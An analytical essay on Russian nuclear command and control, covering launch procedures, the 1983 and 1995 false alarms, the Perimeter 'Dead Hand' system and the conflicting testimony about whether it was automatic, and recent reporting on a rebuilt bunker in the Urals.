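# Russia and the automation of nuclear launch decisions: what the public evidence shows

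## What counts as delegating a nuclear launch decision

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces. Russia inherited its system from the Soviet Union, along with land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and bombers. Part of this arsenal is on constant alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, wrote that the United States and Russia still kept many hundreds of weapons ready to launch within minutes.

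A launch decision is the choice to use nuclear weapons. Delegation means giving another person, or a machine, the power to make that choice. When a leader does this in advance, for use under stated conditions, specialists call it pre-delegation. Automation is a wider term that covers any step a machine performs that a person could perform. Machines could detect an attack, pass on the launch order and carry it out while a person still made the choice, so a state can automate much of the process without delegating the decision.

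Outsiders know the Russian procedure only in outline. The fullest public account comes from Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, draws mostly on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews, and he calls the record fragmentary. He describes the Soviet system and thinks its basic operation has survived in Russia, but he infers this from unchanged geography and strategy, without current documents.

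### From the first warning to the launch

Warning comes from two kinds of sensor. Satellites look for the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and ground radars detect the missile later in its flight. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Barrett explains that operators want both because a fault or stray reflection that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor should not cause one in the other.

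The time this leaves depends on where the missile is launched. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) gives 15 to 30 minutes for the flight of a strategic missile. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, estimated that a missile from an American submarine close to Russia could arrive in about 15 minutes or less. He calculated that in other attacks Russia might detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and that confirmation from both kinds of sensor might come only 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even 10. Postol (2024), in *A Potential Path to an Accident Involving Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a set of slides for an advocacy group, puts the radar warning of a submarine launch at 7 to 8 minutes. All of these figures are estimates, and Podvig's are older than the radars and satellites Russia uses today.

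The next step is assessment, in which the early-warning computers sort an alarm into a threat level, such as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher who served in the Soviet air force, writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) that the system moves from one level to the next automatically. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) The operator reports the warning over a separate channel and can argue that his superiors should block it as an error. The chief designers defended this arrangement by arguing that highly qualified people write the algorithm and test it repeatedly, whereas an operator has less training and is subject to his emotions. Ryabikhin nevertheless holds that the process as a whole cannot work without people.

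The alarm then goes from the command post of the early-warning army to that of the air defence forces (today the aerospace forces) and on to the General Staff. Podvig is unsure whether each post must confirm the alarm before passing it on, or whether the most serious alarms go up automatically and are evaluated afterwards. A false alarm in January 1978 gives a rough idea of the timing. The commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The screen showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

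If the General Staff accepts an alarm as valid, its duty officer opens a conference call over Kavkaz, a secure network for the country's leaders. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a Cheget, the portable terminal that newspapers call the nuclear briefcase. The Cheget feeds into Kazbek, the automated command network of the strategic nuclear forces.

Of the three, the law points to the president as the one who decides. The Federation of American Scientists' *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?* cites the constitution, which makes the president supreme commander, and the military doctrine, which reserves the nuclear decision to him. Accounts of the hardware differ on who else must take part. Ryabikhin says that permission takes effect when the command posts receive a code from at least two terminals.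 The magazine Russian Life (2025) says that the president authorises and both of the others must confirm. The Federation of American Scientists calls the two extra briefcases "a bit of a mystery", and Podvig finds no reliable information on who must join the call, though he is almost certain that the Soviet leader could not order a launch alone. The disagreement matters for delegation because Ryabikhin's rule, read literally, would let the minister and the general release the weapons without the president.

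In peacetime, the combat systems physically cannot carry out a launch order. The leaders must first send a "preliminary command" from the Chegets to bring the systems into working condition. Podvig thinks the leaders might take this step fairly readily because it launches nothing. The General Staff then waits for proof of attack, which in Soviet practice normally meant nuclear explosions on the country's own territory. The leaders could issue the launch order only after this proof arrived, and they could also decline to.

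The alternative is launch on warning, in which missiles leave after the sensors report an attack but before it lands. The Soviet system technically allowed this, and Russia's published nuclear policy has mentioned the option since 2020. Podvig suggests the mention may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. Under launch on warning, the call, the codes, the transmission and the crews' work would have to fit into the 10 to 17 minutes, or less, after both kinds of sensor confirm the attack. No reliable public source divides that interval further, so any figure for one of these steps is a guess. If the leaders wait for explosions, flight time no longer limits them, but their ability to order a launch depends on whether they and their communications survive. The Soviet Union built reserve command posts and the Perimeter system of command rockets in case they did not.

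Crews carry out launch orders. Ryabikhin says almost 6,000 officers are on duty at the combat posts of the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate the land-based missiles. He also describes a newer generation of the command network that can send orders straight to the launchers. That would automate execution without changing who decides to launch, but it could remove an informal check by the crews. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, one obeyed and the others recognised the order as a mistake.

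### A ladder of delegation

Several arrangements lie between a computer that sorts radar echoes and a computer that starts a war. The table lists them from least to most delegation and compares them with the phrase governments use most often, "human in the loop".

| Arrangement | Who or what makes the launch decision | Does "human in the loop" exclude it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A machine filters the warning data | The leaders, using information the machine has sorted | No |
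| A machine recommends a response | The leaders, with the machine's proposal in front of them | No |
| Pre-delegated officers decide | Officers, under conditions the leaders set in advance | No |
| A machine launches unless a person stops it | The machine, subject to a veto | Yes: the person is only "on the loop" |
| A machine launches with no human act | The machine | Yes |

A human is in the loop when a person must act before the system can proceed, and on the loop when the system proceeds by itself unless a person stops it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, takes its definition of "in the loop" from a 2012 US Defense Department rule about weapons in general. It adds that the nuclear powers have not agreed on any definitions of their own.

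The phrase "human in the loop" rules out less than it seems to. An officer in a bunker who has lost contact with the president and launches on standing instructions is in the loop. The phrase also doesn't specify how much that person must know. A president who has eight minutes to decide and a single screen reading "massive launch" is in the loop, even though the machine has shaped nearly all the information he can consider. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that states broadly agree on human control over nuclear use but have not yet specified which actions must remain under human control.

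The timing of the human act also matters. Suppose a leader switches on an automatic system during a crisis, and the system later launches by itself. The stronger view is that the leader made no launch decision, because such a decision has to respond to the situation that has actually arisen, and the leader acted before there was any attack to judge. A defender of the arrangement could still claim that a human was in the loop because the leader switched the system on.

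Loose use of the term "Dead Hand", the popular name for Perimeter, obscures these differences. The term properly describes only a fully automatic system, in which no person acts after activation. Barrett uses it for an automated system that permits a launch without oversight or real-time commands from the national leadership. That description would fit both officers with pre-delegated authority and a computer acting alone.

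### Fixed rules and machine learning

None of the arrangements in the table requires artificial intelligence. Engineers with 1970s electronics could have built a machine that launches missiles by itself, using a list of conditions and a switch that closes once sensors indicate that all of them are met.

Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, distinguish rule-based systems from machine-learning systems. A rule-based system, such as an aircraft autopilot, follows "if-then" instructions written by people. A machine-learning system finds patterns in large sets of data, and its results are probabilistic. Hruby and Miller call both AI, as many authors do. For the Russian case, it is clearer to use the term only for systems that learn. Otherwise it covers both a Soviet relay cabinet and a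 modern neural network, and readers could mistake a claim about the first for news about the second.

Rule-based and learning systems also fail differently. A rule-based system fails when it meets a condition for which nobody wrote a rule, while a learning system fails when it meets a situation unlike its training data. Nuclear attacks and failures of early warning have produced very little training data, so developers would have to simulate much of it. Investigators can trace a fault in a rule-based system afterwards, but with a neural network they may be able to read every parameter and still not learn why the training produced them. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people who do not know how a system reached its assessment cannot be sure that the assessment is correct. Alongside these technical failings, Hruby and Miller list a human one,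 "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's answer too much, which can affect users of either kind of system.

### Two false alarms

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Tensions were high. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that Oko had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Petrov knew its weaknesses better than most because his regular job was refining its software.

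In Podvig's reconstruction of the night, an algorithm reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, together triggering a "missile attack" warning. The computer automatically passed this up the chain. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's visual picture showed no launch, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He reasoned that an attack out of nowhere was unlikely, that a real one would involve more than a few missiles, and that the system was unproven. The ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. A commission later blamed software that had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

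Sources disagree about how close the Petrov incident came to causing a war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* gives the popular version, in which Petrov's judgement may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. Podvig considers the danger somewhat exaggerated, because several command posts above Petrov's would probably have recognised the error without him. In his account, if they had missed it, the most consequential step open to the leadership would have been to issue the preliminary command, and the General Staff would then have waited for explosions that never came. This argument depends on the claim that Soviet leaders would have waited, which the system did not physically force them to do. Still, Podvig's version explains more of what the sources report, including that alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity without leading to a launch.

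The order of events matters for delegation because the alarm had already been sent outside the building when Petrov judged it. His role was to contradict the machine's alarm, which he could do because he had a second source of information and knew something about how the software went wrong. Ryabikhin reports that the designers eliminated the visual channel for operators. He gives no date, but if they did so after 1983, they removed one of the checks Petrov had used.

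The other case began on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole, rose to about 1,500 kilometres and crossed the field of view of the Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk. It was much larger than any earlier rocket from that site and, Barrett notes, apparently looked on radar like a submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance. The most likely explanation for the alarm is that the notice never reached the radar operators.

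In the usual account, the warning went all the way to the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes an alert on all three Chegets, the start of a countdown to a launch decision, and an emergency teleconference between Boris Yeltsin and his advisers. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his terminal. Podvig doubts this account. He knows of no disinterested and informed source who confirms that anyone activated the terminals that day, and he cites some evidence that officials demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin a day later. He seems to have become more doubtful over time. In *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (Podvig 2005), he wrote that the alarm apparently travelled right up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket as harmless, though he noted that the authorities had never disclosed the details. No account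 describes the leaders sending even the preliminary command.

### Five tests for a source

Accounts of the two alarms come from an eyewitness, a president, an anonymous official and popular legend, which are not equally trustworthy. Five questions help to judge such sources, and they apply equally to Russian officials and their Western critics.

1. Did the speaker have access? Petrov sat at the console and Yeltsin had a briefcase. Barrett had neither, and he drew a single diagram of how a false alarm could lead to a launch in either country by assuming that Russian procedures resemble American ones. That is a fair way to build a model, but it adds no evidence about Russia. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks*, likewise say openly that they assumed the response procedures they modelled.

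2. Is the account independent of the others? Podvig's launch sequence relies at several points on one book, Valery Yarynich's *C3* of 2003. An author who repeats either of them does not add a second witness. Nationality is no guarantee either: Ryabikhin, a Russian, says that what people know of Perimeter comes from rumours, mostly in Western media.

3. Is it specific? "At least two terminals" is a claim that another source can contradict, and one does. Ryabikhin also passes on, as unconfirmed, a report that Perimeter's central component runs on artificial intelligence software. The report as he gives it has no date and no named origin, and it does not say what kind of software is meant.

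4. What motive did the speaker have? After the 1995 alarm the Russian military insisted that the command system had worked exactly as it should, which is what any military would want the public to believe. Nuclear deterrence complicates the matter, because officials gain when retaliation looks certain and also gain when they look careful. The same officer may therefore exaggerate automation to one audience and human control to another.

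5. What would it cost the speaker to be found wrong? On the day of the Norwegian launch an unnamed defence ministry source told the news agency Interfax that Russian missile defences had intercepted the rocket. Russia had no such defences in the region, and the agency withdrew the story within about an hour, at no visible cost to the source. A scholar who signs a paper and footnotes it risks more. For a serving officer the incentives may run the other way, since he is likelier to face punishment for a true secret than for a false boast.

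## How the Perimeter system was built to work

The Soviet Union built Perimeter to get a launch order through even if a nuclear attack had killed the leaders or cut their communications. The system combined a reserve command post in a bunker, sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and command rockets. These missiles carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast launch orders in flight.

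### Why the Soviet Union wanted it

Podvig traces the need for Perimeter to the late 1960s, when rival missile design bureaus argued for different strategies in a dispute known as the "small civil war". A government commission chose a "deep second strike", in which the country would absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. This required hardened silos and a command network that could work during a nuclear war, but not many surviving missiles. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If so few missiles were enough, the main risk was that the launch order would not reach them.

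Much of the testimony about what came next comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and engineers that the contractor BDM held for the Pentagon. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects these interviews. One of the longest records is from Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990. In December 1992 he told Hines (*Summary of Interview*) that the Soviet side first worked on preventing unauthorised launches and then turned to "the opposite question", how to guarantee that the weapons would be launched. These aims conflict because any route that carries an order when the leaders are dead might also carry one without their involvement while they are alive. According to Podvig, the designers of the command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large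 asteroid.

Danilevich described a system with many layers. Orders could travel by telephone and radio over many channels, and could come from the General Staff or from the central command posts of the rocket forces, strategic aviation, the navy or the army. He listed the command rockets last.

Other witnesses doubted that the leadership planned to wait. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missiles and their control systems for over thirty years, told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis. He said the people who knew the systems best did not believe that the communications, launchers and missiles could survive an attack and then respond effectively. If Surikov is right, Perimeter was meant to fix a fallback plan for retaliation that the Soviet Union's own specialists distrusted. Podvig, however, writes that the Soviet Union had neither the capability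 nor a plan for a first strike against American strategic forces.

The United States had command rockets too. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System put a radio package on a Minuteman missile, and Danilevich said the Americans had theirs earlier. Most readers know the comparison from Thompson's (2009) Wired article, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. Lovegood (2009), under the same title, reproduces a passage in which Thompson adds that the United States also had seismic and radiation sensors to detect nuclear explosions around the world, but never combined them with the rockets into a retaliation system because it feared accidents.

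Perimeter was kept secret, although a system cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes an explanation from Thompson's Russian sources, Valery Yarynich and a man named Zheleznyakov, who said the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Barrett finds the same idea in the work of Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, and in David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). He also notes that some people consider Perimeter less dangerous than launch on warning.

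The argument is plausible, though some of the people who make it have an interest in presenting the system as benign. Podvig's documents complicate it because they record a 1980s proposal to switch on an automatic mode in a period of threat and to notify the adversary. That proposal was intended to influence Washington as well as Moscow.

### The logic, step by step

Thompson describes a system that lies semi-dormant until a high official switches it on in a crisis, and then works through four if/then conditions, as Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes him. Podvig's account has the same general shape but more detail about the commands. Combined, they give this sequence:

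1. **If** the leadership has not activated the system, **then** nothing follows. **If** it has, the system begins to monitor its sensors. *A human acts here, before any attack.*
2. **If** the sensors show no nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, **then** the system goes on monitoring. **If** they do show one, it checks the links to the General Staff.
3. **If** a link still works, **then** the decision stays with the leadership. **If** all the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the duty crew in the bunker.
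4. **If** the crew decides against a launch, **then** the command rockets stay in their silos. **If** it decides in favour, they fly. *A human acts here, after the apparent attack.*
5. **If** the command rockets fly, **then** they broadcast launch orders, and the surviving missiles that receive them are launched.

Only step 4 is disputed. Perimeter pre-delegates launch authority to officers if the crew is in place, and is a Dead Hand in the strict sense if there is no crew.

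The accounts differ on several details. Thompson writes that "a high official" switches the system on. Podvig says that the leaders' preliminary command also authorises a reserve command post to issue a launch order if certain conditions hold. These may be the same act, but neither author says so. Thompson and Surikov both list seismic and radiation sensors, but Thompson also lists air pressure sensors, while Surikov lists light sensors.

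Step 3 has a weakness regardless of who presses the button, because equipment in a bunker cannot distinguish leaders who are dead from leaders who are alive but cut off. In Podvig's version, the reserve post has to establish "the loss of the leadership" and of the General Staff's central command post, but the equipment can only register that nobody is answering. In Thompson's version, which *The Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes, a dead line to the General Staff is enough for the system to transfer authority to whoever is on duty.

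The crew therefore makes a real decision, but Barrett writes that the operator would have hardly any information beyond the signs of an explosion and the failed links. Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much autonomy the crew would have. Its standing instructions might leave the choice open, or they might tell the officers to launch once a row of lights has turned green. In the second case, a human would still be in the loop, but the leaders would have made most of the decision beforehand.

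In step 5, the command rockets send their orders straight to individual silos, bypassing every intermediate level of command. This removes a safeguard. Most officers at those levels recognised a false order in the mid-1970s, but here they would have no chance to do so.

### Who said that it was automatic, and who said that it was not

Five people account for most of what outsiders believe about step 4.

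| Person | Position | Form of the testimony | Did an automatic trigger enter service? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Missile Forces | Interview, December 1992, written up from notes | Yes, for activation only in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff officer, 1964 to 1990 | Interview, December 1992, transcribed from tape | No, the idea was too dangerous |
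| Viktor Surikov | Former deputy director of a missile research institute | Interview, September 1993, written up from notes | No, the chief of the General Staff refused it |
| Valery Yarynich | Former colonel in the Strategic Missile Forces | His own book (2003) and interviews with journalists | No, a duty crew decides |
| Bruce Blair | Former American missile launch officer | Articles and books from 1993 | Later authors cite him on both sides |

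Korobushin is the main source for the claim that the system was fully automatic. He had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, so his access was excellent. He told Hines that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would launch the command rockets without anyone needing to push a button. He also said the command rockets stood in special silos that could withstand more than twice the blast pressure of ordinary ones. Asked whether an earthquake might trigger the system, he replied that it was not on and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

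The setting of Korobushin's remarks gives some reason for caution. He was answering a question about an American presidential directive on selective nuclear strikes, and he brought up the system to show that such a strategy would have been futile. A retired general speaking to an American interviewer has an obvious motive to make retaliation sound certain, and he faces no penalty for overstating it. Korobushin also shifts tense, from a system that is in place to one that "would have been triggered". The record is based on notes, so the wording may not be his.

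Surikov, who worked more closely with the equipment, contradicts him. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger. He presented it to his institute's director, Mozzhorin, and to Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary responsible for military industry, and both approved. Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". According to Surikov, Korobushin had advised Akhromeev to reject it.

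By Surikov's account, Korobushin, who told Hines in 1992 that the automatic system existed, was the officer who had stopped it. Korobushin may have described a design he knew well as if it had entered service. Or Akhromeev may have refused Surikov's version while another institute built a different one that Surikov never heard about. Nothing in the interviews rules out a second project, but nobody in them describes one.

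Surikov's account is more credible. He named the officials involved, and Hines could check with at least one of them, Mozzhorin, who was also interviewed for the study. Surikov was also speaking against his own interest, since an engineer who wanted to impress a visitor would be more likely to claim that his invention was in service than that a marshal had rejected it. Akhromeev had died in 1991 and could not confirm the story.

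Danilevich supports Surikov, but his interview is confusing. He first said that after a massive hit "a missile was launched" which gave the signal for the automatic use of the remaining weapons. Hines pointed out that in the American system somebody had to push a button to launch the rocket. "Yes, that's right," Danilevich answered, and added that the signal was then transmitted automatically. He could have been agreeing about the American system, the Soviet one or both. When Hines returned to the subject, Danilevich said more clearly that there had been an idea for a system that would retaliate by itself, but that it "was rejected and it was not developed in practice" because it could cause an accidental nuclear war.

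Witnesses probably disagree in part because "automatic" can describe either the link from the sensors to the command rockets or the link from the command rockets to the missiles. Everyone agrees that the second link is automatic, but a Dead Hand requires the first to be automatic as well. An officer who said that Perimeter launches missiles automatically could have been thinking only of the command rockets' broadcast to the missiles, although Korobushin's remark about the button is hard to read that way.

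Danilevich was a strategist rather than an engineer, but he assisted Akhromeev from 1984, so he was well placed to hear about a refusal at the top. He answered from the General Staff and Surikov from the missile industry, so their agreement makes it more likely that they were right. Their answers were not completely independent, though, because Hines raised the system by name with Surikov and told Danilevich that other people had described one.

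Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, make the evidence for an automatic trigger sound stronger than it is. They write that "several of the interviewees" said the trigger had entered service for use in crises, and they cite four interviews. But two of those four interviewees, Danilevich and Surikov, denied it. At most, the claim is supported by Korobushin and Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee official on defence industry who also sat in on Korobushin's interview. Burr and Savranskaya note the usual weaknesses of oral history, such as fading and selective memory. They add that Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely satisfied with it, but the doubts they identify concern the influence of the arms industry, not Perimeter.

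### Yarynich, Blair and their echoes

The account that places a crew in the bunker reached the public mainly through Yarynich. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action* reports that Thompson spoke with him at length. Podvig relies on Yarynich's book to describe the reserve command post and the conditions under which it could act, and Barrett cites the book along with Hoffman and Thompson. Hoffman also drew on Yarynich, so these accounts come from fewer independent sources than they seem to.

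Yarynich is still a good witness by most of the tests. He had served in the missile forces, he gave a specific procedure that others could contradict, and he published it under his own name. Thompson describes him as jumpy and whispering in a Washington restaurant in March 2009, which suggests he thought talking carried a risk. His weak point is motive, because he favored the system and it is easier to defend if its crew can refuse to launch. He called Perimeter "very, very nice" and believed it made war less likely.

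Blair's view is harder to determine. He had been a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles, so his knowledge of Soviet practice was second-hand. According to Thompson, as quoted in Ricorant's *Mertvaya Ruka. Perfect* (2009), Blair and Yarynich had both been writing about Perimeter since 1993. Barrett cites a 1995 book by Blair for the view that the Soviet Union developed the procedures but only partially deployed them. Burr and Savranskaya cite a 2003 newspaper article by Blair for the view that the system became operational with an automatic trigger. Either Blair changed his mind or he used the word "automatic" loosely in one of the two. The Center for Defense Information published Yarynich's book and also carried Blair's article on its website, so agreement between the two men is not independent confirmation.

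After Thompson's article appeared, websites and advocacy groups repeated its account with small changes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described a single man with authority and a launch button, whereas Thompson had written that authority went to whoever was on duty. Thompson reports that former senior officials from the State Department and the White House said they had never heard of Perimeter. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told him he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that". Woolsey may have been surprised or discreet, and none of these American responses helps establish how the system worked.

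The best evidence against a Dead Hand is therefore the Soviet documents that Podvig cites. They show that officials discussed the automatic mode in the 1980s, failed to win enough support for it among the leadership, and never operated the command system that way. The documents were written at the time and did not come from interviews with Americans. They may be incomplete, and they don't cover anything Russia did later. But they are consistent with the accounts of the trigger's designer and a senior strategist, and only Korobushin, perhaps with Kataev, clearly contradicts them. Soviet engineers very probably designed a fully automatic trigger, and the military leadership very probably rejected it.

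### When it was tested and entered service

Perimeter's dates are less certain than popular accounts suggest. Thompson wrote in September 2009 that the Soviet Union had built the system 25 years earlier, which points to about 1984. Histories commonly say that a command rocket passed a launch order to an intercontinental missile in a full flight test in November 1984, and that the system went on combat duty in January 1985. Other accounts give 1983. The dates may differ partly because each author is dating a different stage, since a system of this kind can have working rockets well before it has a bunker, a crew and a place in the war plan.

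In Surikov's story, Akhromeev refused the automatic trigger. Hines inferred that this must have happened after 6 September 1984, when Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff. If both that inference and the usual dates are right, he refused it in the last months before Perimeter entered service, or later. The Soviet Union would then have finished the rockets and the bunker while its leaders were still arguing about the trigger, or had only just stopped. This would explain why well-informed people remembered the result differently. Korobushin gave a much earlier date, 1977, for a system that "could order missile launches", but he was comparing it with American flying command posts and did not call it Perimeter.

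The safest statement is that Perimeter entered service in the mid-1980s, most likely at the start of 1985.

### What would have to fail together

Barrett's paper for RAND includes a fault tree for Perimeter, a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted event through its possible causes. The unwanted event here is a Russian launch in response to a false sign of an American nuclear attack. Causes joined by "and" must all occur, while any one of the causes joined by "or" is enough.

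The launch Barrett describes requires five conditions: Russia's leaders believe they are in a crisis with the United States, an operational Perimeter system exists, they have activated it, the system registers what looks like an American attack, and the operator lets the launch proceed. Barrett assigns no probabilities to these conditions, and by including the system's existence among them, he leaves open whether Russia has an operational Perimeter system.

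The false sign of attack combines an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow with a loss of command communications at about the same time. Barrett considers a meteoroid and a terrorist nuclear bomb as possible causes of the apparent explosion. The bomb would be a real nuclear explosion but a false sign of an American attack. He lists cyberattack, crime and technical accident as possible causes of the communications loss. He also discusses an attack by a third country such as China, which he considers particularly dangerous because it would probably strike the communications at the same moment.

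Meteoroids are a small part of the problem. Barrett cites an estimate that about eight asteroid explosions a year worldwide release at least a kiloton of energy, and about one releases at least 20 kilotons. If these are spread evenly over the Earth, one of at least 20 kilotons would occur within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once in 16,000 years, and one of at least a kiloton about once in 2,000 years. Such an explosion would also have to happen while the system was on, register on the sensors as a nuclear explosion and coincide with a communications failure.

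The two conditions, triggered sensors and lost communications, are separate safeguards whose probabilities can be multiplied only if they have unrelated causes. Barrett draws the loss of communications as its own branch, with its own causes. But in his accompanying scenario, a single terrorist bomb near Moscow both triggers the sensors and cuts the links between the bunker and headquarters.

The figures below are invented to illustrate how much this matters, and none is an estimate of the real risk. Suppose that Perimeter is on for a month during a crisis.

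| Invented figures for one month | Unrelated causes | One shared cause added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors give a false sign of attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of those false signs that come from a real explosion near Moscow | None | 1 in 10 |
| Links are dead at the same time | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 after a real explosion, otherwise 1 in 1,000 |
| **Both conditions met** | **1 in 10 million** | **About 1 in 200,000** |
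| Crew decides to launch | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 after a real explosion, otherwise 1 in 10 |
| **Mistaken launch** | **1 in 100 million** | **About 1 in 400,000** |

In the left-hand column, the chance that both conditions are met is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10 million. In the right-hand column, nearly all of the risk comes from the real explosion, at 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 200,000, which is about fifty times higher. Yet the sensors are no less reliable and the overall failure rate of the links has barely changed, so an engineer who tested each part separately would find almost nothing wrong.

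The blast also affects how the crew responds. In Barrett's scenario, the official in the bunker has felt the explosion, sees it register as nuclear, and has lost ordinary radio and television along with the military links. He does not know that another bomb has gone off near Washington. If he did, he might suspect terrorists. Because their bunker has just shaken, the officers have much less reason to suspect a fault than if they had only seen an alarm, so the table gives them an even chance of launching.

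In the invented case with unrelated causes, a crew prevents nine out of ten mistaken launches that a fully automatic trigger would have made, but with the shared cause it prevents only about half. A person in the bunker helps most when they can recognize the machine's error independently, as Petrov could in 1983. A Perimeter crew could do so only if some source of information survived that did not depend on the same sensors and links as the machine.

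A crisis would prompt the leaders to switch the system on. In Barrett's scenario, it also overloads the communications channels and brings more cyberattacks, so the links would be most likely to fail during the same weeks when their failure would count as evidence of war.

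## Whether Perimeter is still in service

Reports that Perimeter is "active" usually fail to separate three questions: whether the system exists today, whether it is switched on in peacetime, and whether a person must still act before the command rockets fly. There is good public evidence on the first question and fairly good evidence on the second. On the third, a retired general who worked on the system has made a claim that outsiders cannot check.

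### What Russian officers and officials have said

The clearest official statement dates from December 2011, when Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*, published by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul in September 2026, quotes him at some length. Karakaev said that if Russia had to retaliate and could not get the order through to some of its launchers, Perimeter's missiles could relay it to them.

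Karakaev commanded the force he was describing and spoke under his own name. He had the usual motive to make retaliation sound certain, but he claimed only that rockets can relay an order when other links fail. In the remark that Adevărul quotes, he did not say who orders the rockets to launch.

Viktor Yesin, a retired colonel general who headed the main staff of the same force from 1994 to 1996, said in November 2018 that Perimeter "is functioning, and it is even improved". *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* (2018), a post on a blog about Russian defence policy, translates a report by the news agency Interfax-AVN of his interview with the weekly Zvezda. The blogger points out that Yesin did not describe how anyone engages the system or mention the sensors that some accounts say let it work by itself. Yesin also did not say which part of it had improved.

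Yesin was arguing that Russia might have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive attack if the United States put missiles in Europe. He warned that by the time Perimeter came into use, Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived. His statement that the system works is more believable because he does not seem to have been advertising it. But he had left the main staff 22 years earlier, and in Interfax's report he did not explain how he knew about the improvement.

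Inshe TV's *Що таке “Мертва рука” Путіна* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of later reporting, quotes Vladimir Putin telling military commanders in November 2020 about the creation of an "absolutely protected" command post for the strategic nuclear forces. He did not name Perimeter in the quoted passage, but a Russian military unit uses nearly the same phrase, a command post of "absolute" protection, for a bunker in the Urals.

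### The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen

That bunker, Object 1335, lies inside a granite mountain near the village of Kytlym. On 26 September 2026 the Danish outlet Danwatch published *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), its part of a joint investigation with the Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, which investigates the Russian state. The reporters searched more than two million procurement documents. LB.ua's *Медіа* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, lists orders placed between 2018 and 2024 for at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, more than 56,500 tonnes of cement and about 600 kilometres of electrical cable. The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, and the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart.

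Some analysts think the Kremlin deliberately let foreigners see the tenders as a signal, according to Inshe TV. But *Rusia ar moderniza un buncăr nuclear secret din Urali* (Dima, 2026) reports that the Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access to the database, which fits badly with that explanation. The Kremlin did not answer the reporters' questions. Either way, satellite images of the building work support the documents. Russia has clearly built something very large inside the mountain, but orders for steel and cable cannot show whether an officer there must act before a launch.

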